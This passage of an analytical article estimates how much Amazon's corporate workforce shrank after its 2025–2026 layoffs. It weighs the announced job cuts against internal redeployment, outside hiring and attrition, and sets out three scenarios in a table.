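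The five cuts probably total between 1,000 and 2,500 jobs, depending on what "hundreds" means and how many people left the artificial general intelligence group. That is less than 1% of the corporate workforce. Small cuts can also go almost unnoticed. In late 2025 Amazon laid off 84 people in Washington, and KIRO 7 reported that these layoffs were unrelated to the 14,000 job cuts Amazon had announced in October.

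### Why 30,000 cuts do not mean 30,000 fewer people

Soper and Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* that the two large rounds of cuts came to 30,000 positions. However, anyone who moved to a vacant job inside Amazon is still an employee.

Amazon hasn't published how many people found another job this way, and the number can't be worked out from its severance costs. Amazon (2026) recorded $730 million in estimated severance costs for the last quarter of 2025, after $1.8 billion the quarter before. That averages about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs, well below the $129,000 per job that the October round alone seems to have cost. The average could be lower because Amazon expected many people to stay, because the January group had worked there for less time, or because some of the cost fell in 2026.

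Outside hiring matters even more. In June 2026, Amazon was planning to hire 11,000 interns and junior employees that year, according to Hale's *They come in with an energy and excitement* (TechRadar, 2026). While other companies were getting rid of beginners, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said Amazon still wanted them because they bring "an energy and excitement" and a new perspective.

Subtracting these 11,000 from the 16,000 jobs Amazon cut in January does not give the net fall in its workforce. Most interns are students who leave after a few months, and the permanent recruits partly replace people who quit. If one in ten office workers quits each year, Amazon has to hire about 35,000 people a year just to stay the same size.

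Garman's reasons are also compatible with a shrinking workforce. He valued what young people bring to a team, which is a reason to hire them whether or not the team is growing. A company that wants fewer layers of management might prefer several beginners to one expensive manager.

### An estimate of the net change

The change in the corporate workforce since June 2025 is:

**net change = people who found other posts + outside hires − people who quit − jobs cut**

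Only the last term, the number of jobs cut, is known even roughly. The two large rounds and the smaller cuts total 31,000 to 33,000 jobs. The table below shows three sets of assumptions for the other terms.

| | Small fall | Middle | Large fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | −31,000 | −32,000 | −33,000 |
| People who found other posts | +6,200 (20%) | +3,200 (10%) | +1,650 (5%) |
| Outside hires minus people who quit | +10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
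| Net change | −14,800 | −28,800 | −41,350 |

If one in ten quit each year, about 51,000 people would have quit between the memo and early December 2026. An extra 10,000 people therefore means Amazon hired about six people for every five who quit, while a shortfall of 10,000 means it hired about four. The October figure already seems to allow for some new hiring, so the table counts only hires beyond that.

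The middle column gives a fall of about 29,000, or 8% of 350,000. This figure is close to the number of announced cuts only because it assumes that Amazon otherwise hired as many people as it lost, for which there is no direct evidence. It also counts everyone in the December cuts as having left already, although some may stay on the payroll into 2027 or find other jobs at Amazon.

To keep its corporate workforce from shrinking, Amazon would have needed about 80,000 outside hires in the middle case, enough to replace 51,000 people who quit and 29,000 who lost their jobs and left. That is nearly 160 hires for every 100 people who quit. Amazon has hired that fast before, since it seems to have added about 75,000 office workers in the fourteen months to November 2022. But it was then expanding as quickly as it could, whereas since June 2025 its executives have been talking about smaller teams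 and fewer layers of management. It is hard to believe that Amazon was hiring that fast while cutting corporate jobs.

Even so, some parts of Amazon have probably grown. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 39% higher than a year earlier, and the company had more job openings in Washington in May 2026 than any other employer. Such growth requires sales staff, data center planners and engineers for AI services. If AWS was adding thousands of them, the true fall is nearer the small end of the range.

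Other evidence suggests a larger fall. If the Chinese translation of his interview is accurate, Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon would add fewer people than it used to as the business grew. Herrera and Cutter's sources expected from the start that much of the reduction would come from not replacing people who leave. Each 1% of the corporate workforce that left without being replaced would mean another 3,500 jobs lost that layoff notices would not record.

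### What remains unknown

The size of the fall is easier to estimate than the number of office workers left, because the starting number is uncertain. If Amazon had 350,000 office workers in June 2025, the three cases in the table leave about 335,000, 321,000 and 309,000. If it had 323,000, a figure that subtracts the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, they leave about 308,000, 294,000 and 282,000. The two starting points differ by 27,000, nearly as much as the middle estimate of the fall, about 29,000.

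The timing of the decline is also unclear. If most of it came from the two large rounds of cuts, it was largely over by the end of April 2026, and the corporate workforce may have been stable or even growing since then. A few weeks of ordinary hiring could have offset the cuts made after January. But Amazon could equally have been shrinking all year by leaving jobs unfilled. Jassy's forecast covered several years, so a workforce that fell once and then recovered would fit it less well than one that kept falling.

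It is also unclear whether Amazon moved some of the jobs abroad. Senator Gallego asked Jassy in December 2025 whether moving work abroad had influenced the layoffs. If Amazon cut jobs in Seattle and later hired for the same work in another country, its US workforce would shrink, but its worldwide workforce, which Jassy's prediction was about, would stay the same size. Most of the public evidence on individual jobs comes from US layoff notices, which don't cover hiring abroad.

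Amazon's federal reports on its US staff could partly answer this. The company listed about 247,000 managers and professionals in October 2024, and a report for late 2026 that counts them the same way would show whether that number had fallen. It would still include warehouse managers and leave out everyone abroad. A new official corporate headcount would be better evidence, provided that Amazon still counts the same jobs as corporate. If it had moved some customer service staff out of that group, for example, the corporate workforce would look smaller even if nobody had left.
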